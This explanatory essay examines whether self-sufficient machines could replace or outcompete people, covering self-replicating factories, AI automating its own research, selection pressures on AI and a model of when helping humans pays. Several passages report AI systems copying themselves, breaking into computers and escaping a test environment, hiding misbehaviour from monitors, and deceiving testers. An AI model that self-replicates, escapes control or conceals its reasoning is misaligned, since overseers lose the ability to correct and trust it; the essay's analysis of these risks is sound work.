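Living things feed, repair and reproduce themselves. An AI system runs on chips and electricity that people supply by running mines, factories and power stations. Machines could become dominant while still depending on people, as kings depended on farmers. But a successor that can't survive without humans hasn't fully replaced them, and the people who keep it running could threaten to stop.

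The geneticist Walter Bodmer once met three scientists, including the AI pioneers Marvin Minsky and John McCarthy, who tried to persuade him that computers would evolve to succeed humans. In *Some Thoughts on AI Stimulated by Michael Wooldridge's Book*, Bodmer (2022) answers that this can't happen unless computers learn to replicate completely without human help and keep getting better at it. That is a reasonable test of full replacement. But he also claims that computers that can't replicate will never threaten our existence, unless they accidentally start a nuclear explosion. That claim is too strong, because Bodmer himself fears engineered viruses, which reproduce, and a machine wouldn't need to replicate to design one.

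### How a machine could copy itself

In *The General and Logical Theory of Automata* (1951), the mathematician John von Neumann asks whether a machine could reproduce even in principle. He starts with an argument that seems to show it couldn't. A machine that builds another must contain a description of it, as well as equipment to read the description and carry it out. So we might expect every machine to be more complicated than anything it can build, and each generation to be simpler than the last. We know the argument is flawed because animals reproduce without becoming simpler each generation.

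Von Neumann imagined a machine in a reservoir where about a dozen kinds of simple parts float in large numbers. It has four components:

- a constructor, which builds whatever its instructions describe
- a copier, which duplicates instructions without interpreting them
- a controller, which operates the constructor and the copier in the right order
- instructions, which describe the constructor, the copier and the controller.

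To reproduce the machine, the controller first has the constructor build a new constructor, copier and controller from the instructions. The copier then duplicates the instructions, and the controller puts the duplicate into the new machine and releases it. The new machine is identical to its parent, so it can reproduce in the same way.

Von Neumann's self-reproducing machine uses its instructions twice. It follows them to build a new machine, then copies them into that machine. The instructions therefore don't have to include a description of themselves, which would need to contain a description of that description, and so on forever. Cells use DNA in much the same way, and von Neumann worked out the method before anyone knew DNA's structure.

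Von Neumann's machine could also evolve. Its instructions might describe an extra device that plays no part in reproduction. A copying error in that part of the instructions would change the device, but the offspring could still reproduce and pass on the change. Von Neumann concluded that machines below a certain level of complexity can build only simpler machines, while those above it can build machines as complex as themselves or more so.

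He later gave a rigorous version of the proof, using patterns on a grid instead of physical parts. So machine reproduction is logically possible, but the proof assumes that the parts are already available. That assumption can hide much of the work. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982) describes a row of finished robots that each lack only a fuse. A working robot that plugs a fuse into its neighbour has reproduced in a sense, but the factory that made the robots did nearly all the work. At the other extreme, a machine might build its copy from a hot gas of loose atoms. Humans are somewhere in between, since we can't live on bare rock.

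### NASA's lunar factory

Freitas and Gilbreath's volume reports a 1980 NASA summer study that tried to design a factory able to reproduce on the Moon. A spacecraft would deliver a 100-ton "seed". In the first year, robots would pave a platform and put up a canopy of solar panels. After that, mining robots would dig up lunar soil, a chemical plant would separate it into useful materials, and other machines would make parts and assemble them. The factory would produce 100 tons of machinery a year, enough for one copy of itself.

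If every factory built one copy a year, there would be 512 factories in the tenth working year. In the study's other scenario, all the machines would work together on each new copy, so new equipment could start contributing sooner. The number of factories would then multiply by about 2.7 each year, to more than 12,000 in the tenth year. The difference is like that between interest compounded once a year and interest compounded continuously.

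The designers called their main problem closure. A fully self-replicating factory has to obtain all its materials, generate all its energy and control all its processes itself. Making every part is difficult because the machine that makes a part has parts of its own, which may require still more machines. If making each part requires, on average, half a new kind of part, the full list is twice as long as the original one (1 + ½ + ¼ and so on). At nine tenths, it is ten times as long, and at one or more it never ends. Industrial machines on Earth can together make all the parts they need, at least with people operating them. But Freitas and Gilbreath report that nobody knew how small a self-sufficient machine economy could be.

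Earlier studies of manufacturing in space had concluded that 90 to 96 per cent closure was possible. The remaining 4 to 10 per cent, sometimes called "vitamin parts", might include ball bearings, precision instruments and microelectronics. Even 4 per cent matters, because the total imports needed rise as the factories multiply. Each new 100-ton factory would need 4 tons from Earth, so growing from one factory to 512 would take about 2,000 tons. People could stop the growth by stopping the deliveries. For a machine civilisation, microelectronics would be the hardest import to give up, since its intelligence would run on them.

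The study estimated that the instructions for the whole factory would take at most a trillion bits, about as much as the best memory systems of the time could hold. Many phones can now store that much. AI has also made it more plausible that a factory could run without a person to handle every surprise, but by late 2026 nobody had built a factory that could reproduce itself.

### Copying AI and improving it

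In controlled tests, some AI systems have been able to copy themselves to other computers, but they need computers that already exist. This is closer to installing software than to manufacturing a machine. Similarly, a virus puts its DNA into a bacterium and uses the cell's machinery to make more viruses.

Designing better AI is harder than copying it. *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate*, a rough research note by Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill for the research group Forethought, distinguishes three ways AI could speed up its own progress: improving AI software, designing better chips, or helping produce more chips. Software improvements could come first because they don't require new factories.

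The best evidence about software comes from AI companies' reports on themselves, which outsiders can't fully check. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test in which Claude has to speed up the code that trains a small AI model. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average, and by April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

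Anthropic also gave a team of Claude agents the open research problem of whether a weaker AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The company measured how far each method closed the gap between the weak model's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23 per cent of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97 per cent in a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 worth of computing. They designed all the experiments, but people had chosen the problem and decided how to score the results. The method also didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

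OpenAI claims to have reached a similar stage. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by September 2026 the company had built an automated "research intern" able to do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its research division was using 3.1 days of agent work for every day of human work. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* cautions that this figure measures how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. People had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, and people still set the priorities and decided which results to pursue.

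Choosing what to work on may not remain a human job. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had led a project in an unhelpful direction, and asked its models what they would have done next. A separate Claude, which could see how each project turned out, preferred the model's choice to the researcher's 51 per cent of the time for the best model of November 2025, and 64 per cent for the best model of April 2026. The improvement suggests that models are also getting better at choosing research directions. It doesn't show that Claude has better judgement than researchers, because Anthropic picked moments when they had chosen badly.

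Checking the machines' work is another obstacle. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic because Claude writes code faster than people can check it. Anthropic now also has Claude review each change, and estimates that this would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its public website. A company could remove the bottleneck by reducing human review, but it would then understand less of what its machines were doing.

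AI design could become fully automated within a few years if these trends continue. But a machine that could design a perfect successor would still need computers to run it on.

### Data centres and chips

AI can already fix some problems in a data centre. At Anthropic, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the system and very little guidance, and in about two hours it found the setting responsible and confirmed a fix. The company estimated that a person would have needed two or three days.

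Hardware faults still require someone to go to the machine. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, it reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. Most came from hardware faults. Software restarted the work in nearly every case, and staff had to intervene substantially only three times. But technicians have to replace failed chips and maintain the pumps, cables and cooling systems.

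Making new chips is probably the hardest part of self-sufficiency. The most advanced chips take about three months to make and can go through more than a thousand steps. Automated vehicles already carry the silicon wafers between machines, but people install and repair those machines and work out why a batch has failed. The most advanced chips also require a machine that only the Dutch company ASML makes. The machine produces the light it needs by hitting 50,000 droplets of molten tin a second with a laser, and it has more than 100,000 parts from suppliers around the world. A machine civilisation would have to replace that network of suppliers or find a simpler way to make chips.

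Machines that lost their human workers could have some time to take over their work, because existing chips would last for a while. If a tenth of the remaining chips failed each year and nobody made more, about a third would be left after ten years. The machines would therefore become less capable while they faced an enormous repair job. A machine able to plan ahead would build its own chip factories before it tried to do without people.

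### Robots, mines and power

Factories around the world had about 4.7 million industrial robots in 2024, according to the International Federation of Robotics. The Japanese company FANUC uses robots to build robots, and parts of its factories can run unattended for weeks. But most industrial robots repeat fixed movements in places engineers arranged for them, and people bring in what the robots can't make and fix what goes wrong.

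Newer robots are more flexible. In November 2025 the company Figure reported that its humanoid robots had loaded more than 90,000 metal parts at a BMW plant over eleven months. That work is useful, but it is one task in a familiar place. Homes are less predictable, and when the company 1X began taking orders for a household robot in October 2025, it planned to have human operators guide the robot remotely through chores it hadn't learnt.

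In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, argues that intelligence is what machines lack to do skilled physical work without people. He points out that people have used remotely controlled arms to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and later used such machines to build underwater structures and perform surgery. The hardware can therefore do skilled work when something competent controls it. An AI that could do any remote job could operate these machines, and so could do physical work too.

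Binder's argument is convincing for tasks that people already do by remote control. It is less convincing for jobs that depend on touch, such as feeling whether a thread has caught or reaching a cable behind a pipe. Engineers could get around some of these problems by redesigning equipment for robots. But existing power stations and chip factories suit human hands, and machines would have to keep them running until they had built replacements.

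Mining is already more automated than most physical work. Staff in Perth supervise driverless trucks and trains at Rio Tinto's iron mines in Western Australia from about 1,500 kilometres away, though people still maintain the vehicles and deal with unusual conditions. Power stations also run largely automatically, but crews have to repair power lines after a storm. These industries need far fewer workers than they once did, but to become self-sufficient, machines would have to replace the remaining workers in every essential industry.

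### How fast a robot economy could grow

If machines could do all this work, their numbers might grow very quickly. Binder estimates how quickly from American government tables that record what each of 402 industries bought from the others in 2017. They show, for example, how much electricity and ore it takes to make aluminium, and how much aluminium goes into aircraft. Other tables list each industry's buildings and equipment. Binder adds the cost of robots and computers to do the human work, then uses a method devised by von Neumann to calculate the maximum growth rate of the whole system.

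He finds that output could double about once a year, or in well under two years if he allows for construction delays. Today's economy grows much more slowly because there's little point in building a factory without workers to staff it. People also consume about four fifths of what the economy produces, and most investment replaces things that have worn out. An automated economy could make its own workers and put nearly all its output into growth. A $30,000 robot that replaced one worker costing $30 an hour would pay for itself after 1,000 hours, or about six weeks of continuous work.

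*The Industrial Explosion*, a Forethought essay, reaches a similar figure for robot factories that use current physical technology. It predicts an earlier stage in which AI directs human workers and raises physical output tenfold within a few years. Machines would then make many of the decisions but still need human labor. The essay suggests that tiny machines might eventually copy themselves within days or weeks, though nobody knows how to build them.

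| Estimate | Doubling time | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Lunar workshops of 1978–80, in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* | 90 days | the factories replicate only part of themselves |
| NASA study, in Freitas and Gilbreath | 1 year | a factory can make all its own parts |
| *The Industrial Explosion* | about 1 year at first | AI does all the thinking and robots do all the physical work |
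| Binder | about 1 year | machines do all the work and reinvest as much as possible |
| Binder, with half of output going to people | 20 months | machines reinvest the other half |
| Binder, without fossil fuels | closer to 2 years than 1 | solar, batteries and nuclear power at present costs |

A doubling time of a year is plausible for part of an economy. American factories made about 6,000 military aircraft in 1940 and 96,000 in 1944, which is four doublings in four years. But they did this by taking workers and metal from other industries, which an entire economy can't do. Binder accepts that growth would start slowly, because capable robots and the machine tools needed to make more of them are now scarce. He expects electricity generation to take about four years to double the first time and two years the second.

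The most questionable assumption is that AI can do all human work. Binder himself thinks current systems are not close to this, so he is calculating what would follow if they got there. Other economists assume weaker AI and get much smaller numbers. A Nobel laureate whose analysis Binder criticises estimated that AI would add about 1 per cent to American output over a decade, assuming that it would hardly improve. The two estimates barely conflict, because they are based on different assumptions about what AI will be able to do.

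Binder's figures also rely on average costs in 2017, but a rapidly growing economy would have to use poorer ores and less convenient sites. He replies that mining is only about 1 per cent of output, so even large increases in its cost would do little to slow growth. That answer works for the first few doublings. Growth on Earth couldn't continue at this pace for long, since after about thirteen doublings, today's energy use would equal all the sunlight that reaches the planet. Still, eight doublings would make the machine economy more than 200 times as large.

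Another common objection is that adoption will be slow, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect the effects of AI to take decades. Binder thinks delays would only postpone the explosion, because any country that allowed the robots would become much richer than its rivals. That may be true, but a twenty-year delay would give people more time to decide how much control to hand over.

Binder's reply about jobs that machines can't do is less relevant to self-sufficiency, because it concerns how large a robot economy could grow. He argues that if people still had to do one task in twenty, production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of workers, since everyone could move to the remaining tasks. But the machines would still stop if people stopped working, so the economy would not be self-sufficient. Its human workers might therefore keep a great deal of bargaining power. They would lose it if machines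 learnt the remaining tasks, or if too few workers were willing to strike together.

One reader of *The Industrial Explosion* suggested that living robots would grow faster than mechanical ones. According to the comment, fruit flies can double their total mass every one to three days, and they don't need a global supply chain. An AI might grow huge numbers of small creatures and reassemble their tissue into larger working animals, as a caterpillar's body becomes a butterfly's. This is far beyond present biology, but if it worked, machines could be in charge of a workforce made up mostly of living animals.

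### Would a solar storm stop the machines?

Even a self-sufficient machine economy might be more fragile than life. The science website Techno-Science argues that machines would always face the risk of everything failing at once. Robots would need working factories to replace their chips, and the factories would need working robots. A severe solar storm could stop both, leaving no machine to restart them. Humans would survive and could gradually rebuild, so an intelligent machine would have a selfish reason to keep us alive.

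The strongest known geomagnetic storm, the Carrington Event of 1859, disrupted telegraphs around the world. Techno-Science cites a 2017 study that put the chance of a comparable storm at between 3 and 10.3 per cent per decade, and concludes that over several centuries one is almost certain to cause a global blackout. At those rates, the chance of at least one such storm in 300 years is 60 to 96 per cent. These figures don't measure how likely the storm is to cut off power everywhere or do lasting damage.

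Solar storms mostly threaten long power lines and satellites. A storm changes the Earth's magnetic field, which drives currents through long conductors. In an extreme storm the voltage might reach 10 volts per kilometre, or 5,000 volts along a 500-kilometre power line. Across a circuit board ten centimetres wide, it would be about a thousandth of a volt. So the storm could overheat large transformers and bring down the grid, but it wouldn't directly destroy the chips in a data centre. In March 1989 a storm blacked out Quebec in less than two minutes, and most customers had power again about nine hours later. A Carrington-sized storm would be worse, especially if it wrecked many transformers, which can take years to replace.

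A capable machine economy could prepare for this. The eruption that caused the Carrington Event took about 17 hours to reach the Earth, so machines monitoring the Sun would have time to disconnect the longest power lines. The economy could also keep spare transformers, install devices that block the unwanted currents, and give some data centres their own solar panels and batteries. Repair robots could be kept in storage with copies of all the information they needed, and unlike animals, they might survive being switched off for a year.

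These precautions cost money, and competition might lead machines to neglect them, just as it can lead companies to neglect theirs. But they would be far more practical than relying on human survivors. People also depend on the grid, for clean water and for moving food to cities, and a long blackout could kill a large share of them. The survivors would need years to restore industry and perhaps decades to make advanced chips again. A warehouse full of robots could help machines recover much faster.

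Biology has the advantage of needing little to start again, since a few seeds and some soil can restart a farm but a few robots can't restart a chip factory. Living things also repair themselves by making their own parts, a process called autopoiesis, and people live in places that have no supply chain for machines. These advantages matter most in disasters that nobody foresaw, because the right spare parts can't be stockpiled in advance. But machines would survive some disasters that could kill every human, such as a plague.

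If machines kept people as insurance, they wouldn't need to keep all eight billion or let them decide anything. A few thousand people with farms, tools and a good library might be enough, and they would have no more say over the planet than mountain gorillas have now.

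## Would competition favour machines over people?

Machines that could look after themselves might still live alongside people and leave them in charge. Whether they would depends partly on competition. If AI systems that disregard people spread faster than those that help them, people could lose control even if no person or machine intended it.

### Hendrycks's argument

The best-known version of this worry comes from Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). He argues that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development, because companies and armed forces compete, and that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour. If both premises are right, the most influential AI systems will probably be selfish, meaning that they will pursue their own ends with little regard for humans.

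He illustrates the first premise with a story about the near future. Companies adapt AI agents to their own needs, so the agents vary. Companies with weaker designs copy better ones, so successful traits last. Some designs spread and others disappear, and together these conditions are enough for natural selection to act on the agents.

Competition favours selfish agents when some companies set looser limits than others. One company might tell its agent not to break the law, while a less scrupulous rival tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent has all the first one's options, plus some profitable illegal ones. Even if it rarely uses them, it does slightly better over the years, and other companies notice and copy it. If agents of the second kind start as 1 per cent of the total and spread 10 per cent faster in each round of copying, they become the majority after about fifty rounds.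 Fifty human generations take more than a thousand years, but developers could get through fifty versions of an agent much sooner, and Hendrycks thinks AI that rewrites its own code could do it within an hour.

Competition also gradually weakens human supervision. At first, staff check an AI agent's work carefully. After months without a serious error, the company cuts the checks to save money and gives the agent vaguer instructions, then a bank account, then the power to hire and fire. A rival that keeps checking everything falls behind. Once AI systems design their own replacements, people have less influence over the systems that follow.

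Hendrycks's argument differs from the one about instrumental goals, which is about what a capable planner would find useful. His could apply to systems that plan very little, because selfish systems spread whether or not they foresee it. It also means that one careful developer can't solve the problem, since less careful developers would supply the agents that win.

But selfish agents win only if selfishness gives them an advantage. Suppose a crime earns a company $1 million, with a one-in-ten chance of detection and a fine of $20 million. On average the company loses $1 million by committing it, so law-abiding agents should spread. Hendrycks accepts that people can change the incentives and proposes regulation, limits on what agents can do, and institutions that reward cooperation. However, the chance of detection may fall as agents get better at hiding what they do.

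### Who controls the breeding?

Boudry and the philosopher Simon Friederich wrote *The selfish machine* largely in reply to Hendrycks. They accept that AI systems evolve in a broad sense, but compare the process to dog breeding. An essay published by Human Progress explains that breeders don't let dogs that attack people have puppies, so dogs have become friendly to us even though wolves aren't. Some breeders wanted aggression towards other animals and got pit bulls and rottweilers, which suggests that the result depends on what the breeder wants. On this view, an animal is domesticated when people control its reproduction. House cats are only partly domesticated because most roam freely.

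By this standard, AI is thoroughly domesticated. Companies decide which models to train further and which to drop, and customers and regulators push companies towards obedient, helpful systems. This can produce chatbots that flatter their users and are irritatingly cautious, but such behaviour is nearly the opposite of selfishness.

Hendrycks's agent breaks the law when it can get away with it. Boudry would say that a greedy company bred it to make money, much as tobacco companies designed cigarettes to be addictive, so the harm comes from human intentions and not from blind evolution. That is a reasonable account of who is to blame, but it is less reassuring about the outcome. If such agents ended up running most of the economy, the public would have lost control of it, whatever the companies had intended.

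Boudry and Friederich also agree with Hendrycks about one case. They write that superintelligent AI systems could be a grave danger to human societies if they began to reproduce without human supervision. They call this "going feral", the term for domesticated animals that return to living wild. The review *Getting Back to Nature* notes that feral animals and plants have often frustrated people by showing that domestication can be reversed. But feral animals don't immediately become like their wild ancestors. A commenter on one of Boudry's essays points out that feral dogs still wag their tails and are more likely to lick people than bite them. Feral AI might also stay docile for a while, though a system that goes through many generations in a year could lose its docility much faster than a dog.

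### The 2026 exchange in PNAS

*Evolvable AI*, by Müller and colleagues, appeared in April 2026 in *PNAS*, the journal of the US National Academy of Sciences. They describe a breeder setting, which is much like domestication, and an ecosystem setting, which is much like going feral because people don't control reproduction. They think the ecosystem setting is more dangerous because selfish replication there leads to cheating, parasitism and deception, even in very simple systems.

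Their evidence includes Tierra, a digital world that the biologist Tom Ray built more than thirty years ago. According to The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*, small programs in Tierra copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time. Nobody gave the programs a goal, and they were far too simple to intend what they did. Even so, some evolved into parasites that skipped the most resource-intensive parts of copying and stole what they needed from their neighbours. Their hosts became resistant, and then other programs exploited the parasites.

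The rabies virus is a real example of the same point. Inside Science's *How the ‘King of Viruses’ Makes Its Hosts Act Like Monsters* (2017) describes how it makes friendly dogs and shy wild animals ferocious, so that they spread it by biting. The virus has no brain and no plan, but variants that happened to make their hosts bite reached more hosts and so became common. Müller and colleagues conclude that AI could learn or evolve to manipulate people long before it was more intelligent than we are.

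But the rabies example doesn't show that a stupid replicator could take our place. Rabies has infected mammals for thousands of years without gaining control of the planet, and it spreads badly among humans because it doesn't usually make us bite. Still, a replicator can do immense damage without being in control. When cyanobacteria began releasing oxygen, they made much of the Earth uninhabitable for earlier microbes. Müller and colleagues worry about something similar, because AI systems and people need some of the same resources. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, they expect any efficient self-replicating system to eventually divert resources that we need to survive.

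They also doubt that the breeder setting would stay safe. Farmers have bred cows for milk and maize for bigger cobs, and neither trait helps the cow or the maize escape. Developers breed AI for intelligence, the trait that lets humans control cows, so each improvement would narrow the gap in intelligence on which human control depends. Boudry answers that developers have improved chess programs for decades, to the point where no grandmaster can beat them, without making them harder to control. But skill at chess is useful only for chess. A system that gets better at writing software, finding security flaws and predicting what people will believe is acquiring skills that would help it escape, even if nothing yet makes it use them that way.

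If some systems escaped, trying to destroy them could make the problem worse. Imagine a billion copies of a program, of which a thousand are good at hiding. Each purge deletes 99.9 per cent of the ordinary copies but only half of those that hide. After three purges, about one ordinary copy and 125 hidden ones remain. If these multiply, nearly all their descendants will be good at hiding. Antibiotics select for resistant bacteria in the same way. Müller and colleagues therefore want humans to have complete, central control over AI reproduction.

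### Boudry's letter and the authors' reply

Boudry replied in a letter to *PNAS*, *Domesticated, not feral*. He agrees that blind evolution of AI would be dangerous, but thinks Müller and colleagues exaggerate how close we are to it. He had already made this argument at greater length in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*

One of their examples is the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which AI agents rewrite their own code and produce new agents. People still act as breeders in this form of evolution. Boudry points out that an agent gets to have offspring mainly by doing well on two sets of coding problems that people chose. None of the agents reproduces outside the experiment.

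Müller and colleagues also argued that people are losing control because anyone can copy and modify a model whose weights are public. Some users will select for engagement or for skill at hacking, whatever the original developer wanted. Boudry replies that this is still breeding, but by many breeders. Medieval farmers developed crops without any central plan, and dogs became more varied because people wanted different things from them. He thinks a variety of breeders makes it less likely that all AI will end up selfish. That may be right about the average system, but a single dangerous lineage could be enough to cause a disaster, and more breeders means more chances that somebody will produce one.

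Boudry doesn't expect disaster even if some systems go feral. Computer viruses have been in an arms race with security software for decades, and neither side has won for good. Parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. He expects obedient AI to help us hunt down feral systems.

The comparison with parasites offers limited reassurance. A parasite that kills all its hosts dies with them, but machines that could run their own mines and power stations would not need a host. They would be more like a competing species, and competitors do cause extinctions. Boudry admits that humans wiped out several species of large animals in the late Pleistocene, but argues that those animals were much less intelligent than their hunters and had no technology, whereas feral AI would face domesticated AI. Our safety would then depend on the domesticated systems being at least as capable as the feral ones and continuing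 to act in our interests.

In their July *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue that nobody should wait for certainty when the possible outcomes include the collapse of society. They also give three specific reasons for concern. Developers can judge a complex system only by its behaviour, so tests may miss a rare but catastrophic fault. Deception gives a system leverage over people, whether the deception evolved or came from training. AI systems have already copied themselves without being explicitly asked to, and have broken into other computers to install copies. They concede that this copying isn't yet a result of evolution, but say that it could lead to the ecosystem setting.

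Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, answers that caution can also do harm. When several countries suspended the AstraZeneca vaccine for fear of blood clots, they left people exposed to COVID, which caused more clots than the vaccine did. He also points out that breeders judged dogs by their behaviour for thousands of years without knowing any genetics. This is true, but a hidden fault in a dog might lead it to bite a child, whereas a faulty AI system could have millions of copies at work before anyone noticed.

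Their sharpest disagreement is about deception. Boudry considers a moth's false eyespots deceptive because they help the moth's genes spread. A language model that lies gains nothing, because its future copies don't depend on whether anyone believes the lie. Like Estep, he thinks the model is imitating people in its training data.

That is less clear for a model under test. Companies release the versions that seem safe, so a version that only seems safe has better prospects than one that openly misbehaves. There is some evidence that training can have this effect. In a 2025 experiment by Baker and colleagues, cited in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026), developers penalised AI models whenever their written reasoning revealed misbehaviour. Under strong pressure, the models kept misbehaving but stopped revealing it, which nobody wanted. So human control over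 reproduction doesn't guarantee that people get the traits they mean to select for, because they can select only on what they see. The NESS's *Evolving AI* (2026) raises a similar doubt about testing evolving systems in isolation, since a system might deceive its testers into releasing it.

In practice the two sides want similar things. Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents. What a regulator would need is a way to tell when a system is becoming one. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, suggest checking five properties:

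- whether it can start new copies of itself
- whether its prompts, memories or code persist from one version to the next
- whether it can change them
- whether something, such as sales or success at evading controls, favours some versions over others
- whether it can reach the outside world, for example through a browser or a cloud account.

They would also require developers to record each system's ancestry, and would forbid systems from obtaining cloud computing or deploying themselves without supervision. They ask whether a system can become a lineage, which a test of intelligence wouldn't reveal.

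On the evidence so far, Boudry is closer to right about the present. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 escaped their test environment, but they didn't establish a lasting population elsewhere, and OpenAI still decided which models to train and release. But the incident weakens his claim that AI is fully domesticated, since developers have less control than they think if their agents keep escaping.

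### When it pays to help people

Both sides in this exchange argue mostly by analogy with animals and viruses. Andrew Lo and Chaoyi Zhao of MIT instead built a mathematical model and published it in draft in November 2026. They start from Butler's suggestion that machines would treat us kindly because they need us, and ask when natural selection would produce such kindness.

Even if AI systems need people, competition may not favour the systems that help them. Suppose some AI systems spend part of their resources on public health, and people become more numerous and prosperous. Those people can then build and maintain more AI of every kind, including systems that did nothing for them. Only the helpful systems have given up resources, but their rivals benefit too, so the rivals spread faster. Helping can persist only if the systems that help gain something the others don't.

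Lo and Zhao find that shared failures can give an advantage to models that help people. Copies of a model have the same weights and often run on the same infrastructure, so a software fault, a power shortage or an ordered shutdown can stop all of them at once. If people then restore the copies that helped them, the benefit of helping comes after a disaster, in return for a small disadvantage in every normal period.

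In a simplified case, helpers get no reward in normal times, AI systems can't restore themselves, and people restore only helpers. Each cycle of training and deployment has a probability *p* of failure. In a normal cycle, helping reduces the number of new copies a copy produces by a fraction *c*. Selection then favours lineages in which a share *p*/*c* of the copies help. If the probability of failure is 0.1 and helping halves the number of new copies, the favoured share is 20 per cent.

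The following figures show why the best share is between zero and 100 per cent. The assumptions are that a lineage without helpers doubles in each normal cycle, that a failure occurs in one cycle in ten, and that people replace helpers one for one after a failure.

| Share of copies that help | Growth over nine normal cycles | Growth over all ten cycles |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 512-fold | extinct |
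| 5% | 408-fold | 20-fold |
| 20% | 198-fold | 40-fold |
| 50% | 38-fold | 19-fold |
| 100% | none | none |

The completely selfish lineage is far ahead until the failure, when it loses everything. The completely helpful one survives the failure but never grows. Because growth multiplies from one cycle to the next, a lineage does better if it gives up some growth in every cycle to avoid a near-total loss.

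People will sometimes restore the wrong systems. If an unhelpful copy's chance of restoration is *s* times a helper's, the favoured share becomes *p*/*c* − (1 − *p*)*s*/(1 − *s*). With the same numbers and *s* = 0.1, that is 0.2 − 0.1, or 10 per cent. Above about *s* = 0.18 it is zero, so the incentive vanishes even if people are about five times as likely to restore a helper as an unhelpful copy.

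In the full model, people can also reward helpful systems in normal times, with money, data or hardware. If these rewards go to the systems that help, and make up for what those systems lose by helping, selection favours systems that always help. People could therefore do much better than 20 per cent, provided they can tell which systems are really helping and are willing to reward them.

### What happens as machines become more independent

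The insurance loses its value once AI systems can restore themselves. In an example from Lo and Zhao, the probability of failure is 2 per cent and helping reduces a system's reproduction by 10 per cent. Helpful behaviour disappears when the systems' own capacity for restoration reaches about a fifth of what people provide, while machines still get most of their help from people. This happens even if people never restore the wrong systems.

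The change could be sudden. A lineage can spend resources on helping people or on its own means of recovery, such as spare hardware and backups that need no human operator. Selection favours whichever gives more protection for the same resources. Once self-repair gives more, the favoured share of helpful behaviour drops straight to zero. AI systems could also become less dependent on us without any new technology. If people can restore only a fixed number of systems and the AI population keeps growing, each system is less likely to be restored by people, so its own limited ability to recover matters more.

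People may also stop checking which AI systems are helpful, because checking takes effort and everyone benefits from helpful AI whether or not they checked. In the model, if the benefits are equally available to everyone, checking dies out, and so does the helpful behaviour. If the people who check keep some of the benefit for themselves, checking can survive, but usually only if enough people do it from the start.

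Even where selection favours some helpful behaviour, there may be too little of it to keep people alive. Lo and Zhao assume that helpful activity makes the human population grow and selfish activity makes it shrink, and that both effects get stronger as AI becomes more abundant. If the effects are equally strong and can grow without limit, at least half of what AI does has to be helpful for people to survive. An AI population that was helpful 15 per cent of the time could flourish while humanity died out, as long as the AI population could keep growing without people.

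Chance can decide the outcome. More people can restore more AI systems, which makes helping people more worthwhile, and more help means more people. A fall in population or in help can likewise lead to further decline in both. Lo and Zhao simulated 1,000 histories that began identically and differed only in when failures struck. In 52 per cent of them, AI became helpful enough for people to thrive within ten human generations. In the histories they describe, early failures benefited people by slowing the growth of AI while the human population was still building up its capacity to help.

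The model's result is more reassuring if AI can't restore itself at all. AI can still harm people and reduce their numbers, but fewer people are then left to restore it, so the next failures do it more damage. As AI declines, people recover. This gives some support to Butler's argument from dependence, although dependence here limits the harm to people without making AI benevolent.

In the model, people can avoid this by refusing to copy selfish systems, provided the penalties are strong enough to make selfishness a disadvantage. But because inspectors make mistakes, very strong penalties can favour systems that pretend to be helpful or evade inspection. If people later lift the restrictions without rewarding helpful behaviour in some other way, that behaviour gradually disappears.

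These results come from a theoretical model whose main quantities nobody has measured for real AI systems, and they depend heavily on some of its assumptions. For example, selection favours a mixture of helpful and selfish behaviour only if copies of a system act independently. If they all do the same thing at once, selection favours a single kind of behaviour, which would be selfishness in the case where unhelpful copies have a tenth of the helpers' chance of restoration. Such uniform behaviour is plausible, because copies of one AI model often respond alike to the same situation.

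People in the model also adapt more slowly than real people. They inherit the habit of checking or not checking, so it spreads over generations of 25 to 30 years, while AI goes through 25 to 120 generations in the same time. Real governments and companies can change policy within months of a bad experience. That is a reason to be less pessimistic about free riders, a familiar problem that taxes and public inspectors can often deal with.

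Finally, the model counts people, and a large population can still be powerless. Chickens outnumber us about three to one. People might grow in number indefinitely under helpful machines and have no more control over the planet than chickens do. (The model also treats humans and AI as two separate populations, and would need rebuilding if they merged into a single evolutionary individual.)

### Firms and states that stop needing people

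Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that competition could cost people their influence even if every AI system did exactly what its owner wanted. They say economies and governments serve ordinary people as well as they do partly because people vote, choose what to buy and complain when things go wrong, and partly because these institutions can't function without them. Employers have to offer wages that workers will accept, and rulers who need soldiers and taxpayers have to keep them reasonably content.

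AI could remove the second reason, and competition would push institutions to let that happen. Suppose a firm spends $60 of every $100 it earns on staff. If machines could do the same work for $20, the firm could cut its prices by 40 per cent and make the same profit. A rival that kept its staff out of loyalty would lose its customers, including many who approved of that choice. Countries face similar pressure. A government that put people in charge of every military decision might lose to one that didn't, and a country that protected human jobs might have less to spend on weapons and research than its neighbours.

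Once institutions need people less, the other protections weaken too. People without wages have less to spend, so firms respond less to what they want. Companies that have grown rich through automation can lobby for laws that favour more of it. If AI also produces most of the news and entertainment, it will influence what voters think they want. Each change makes the next easier, and a majority may never clearly choose the result.

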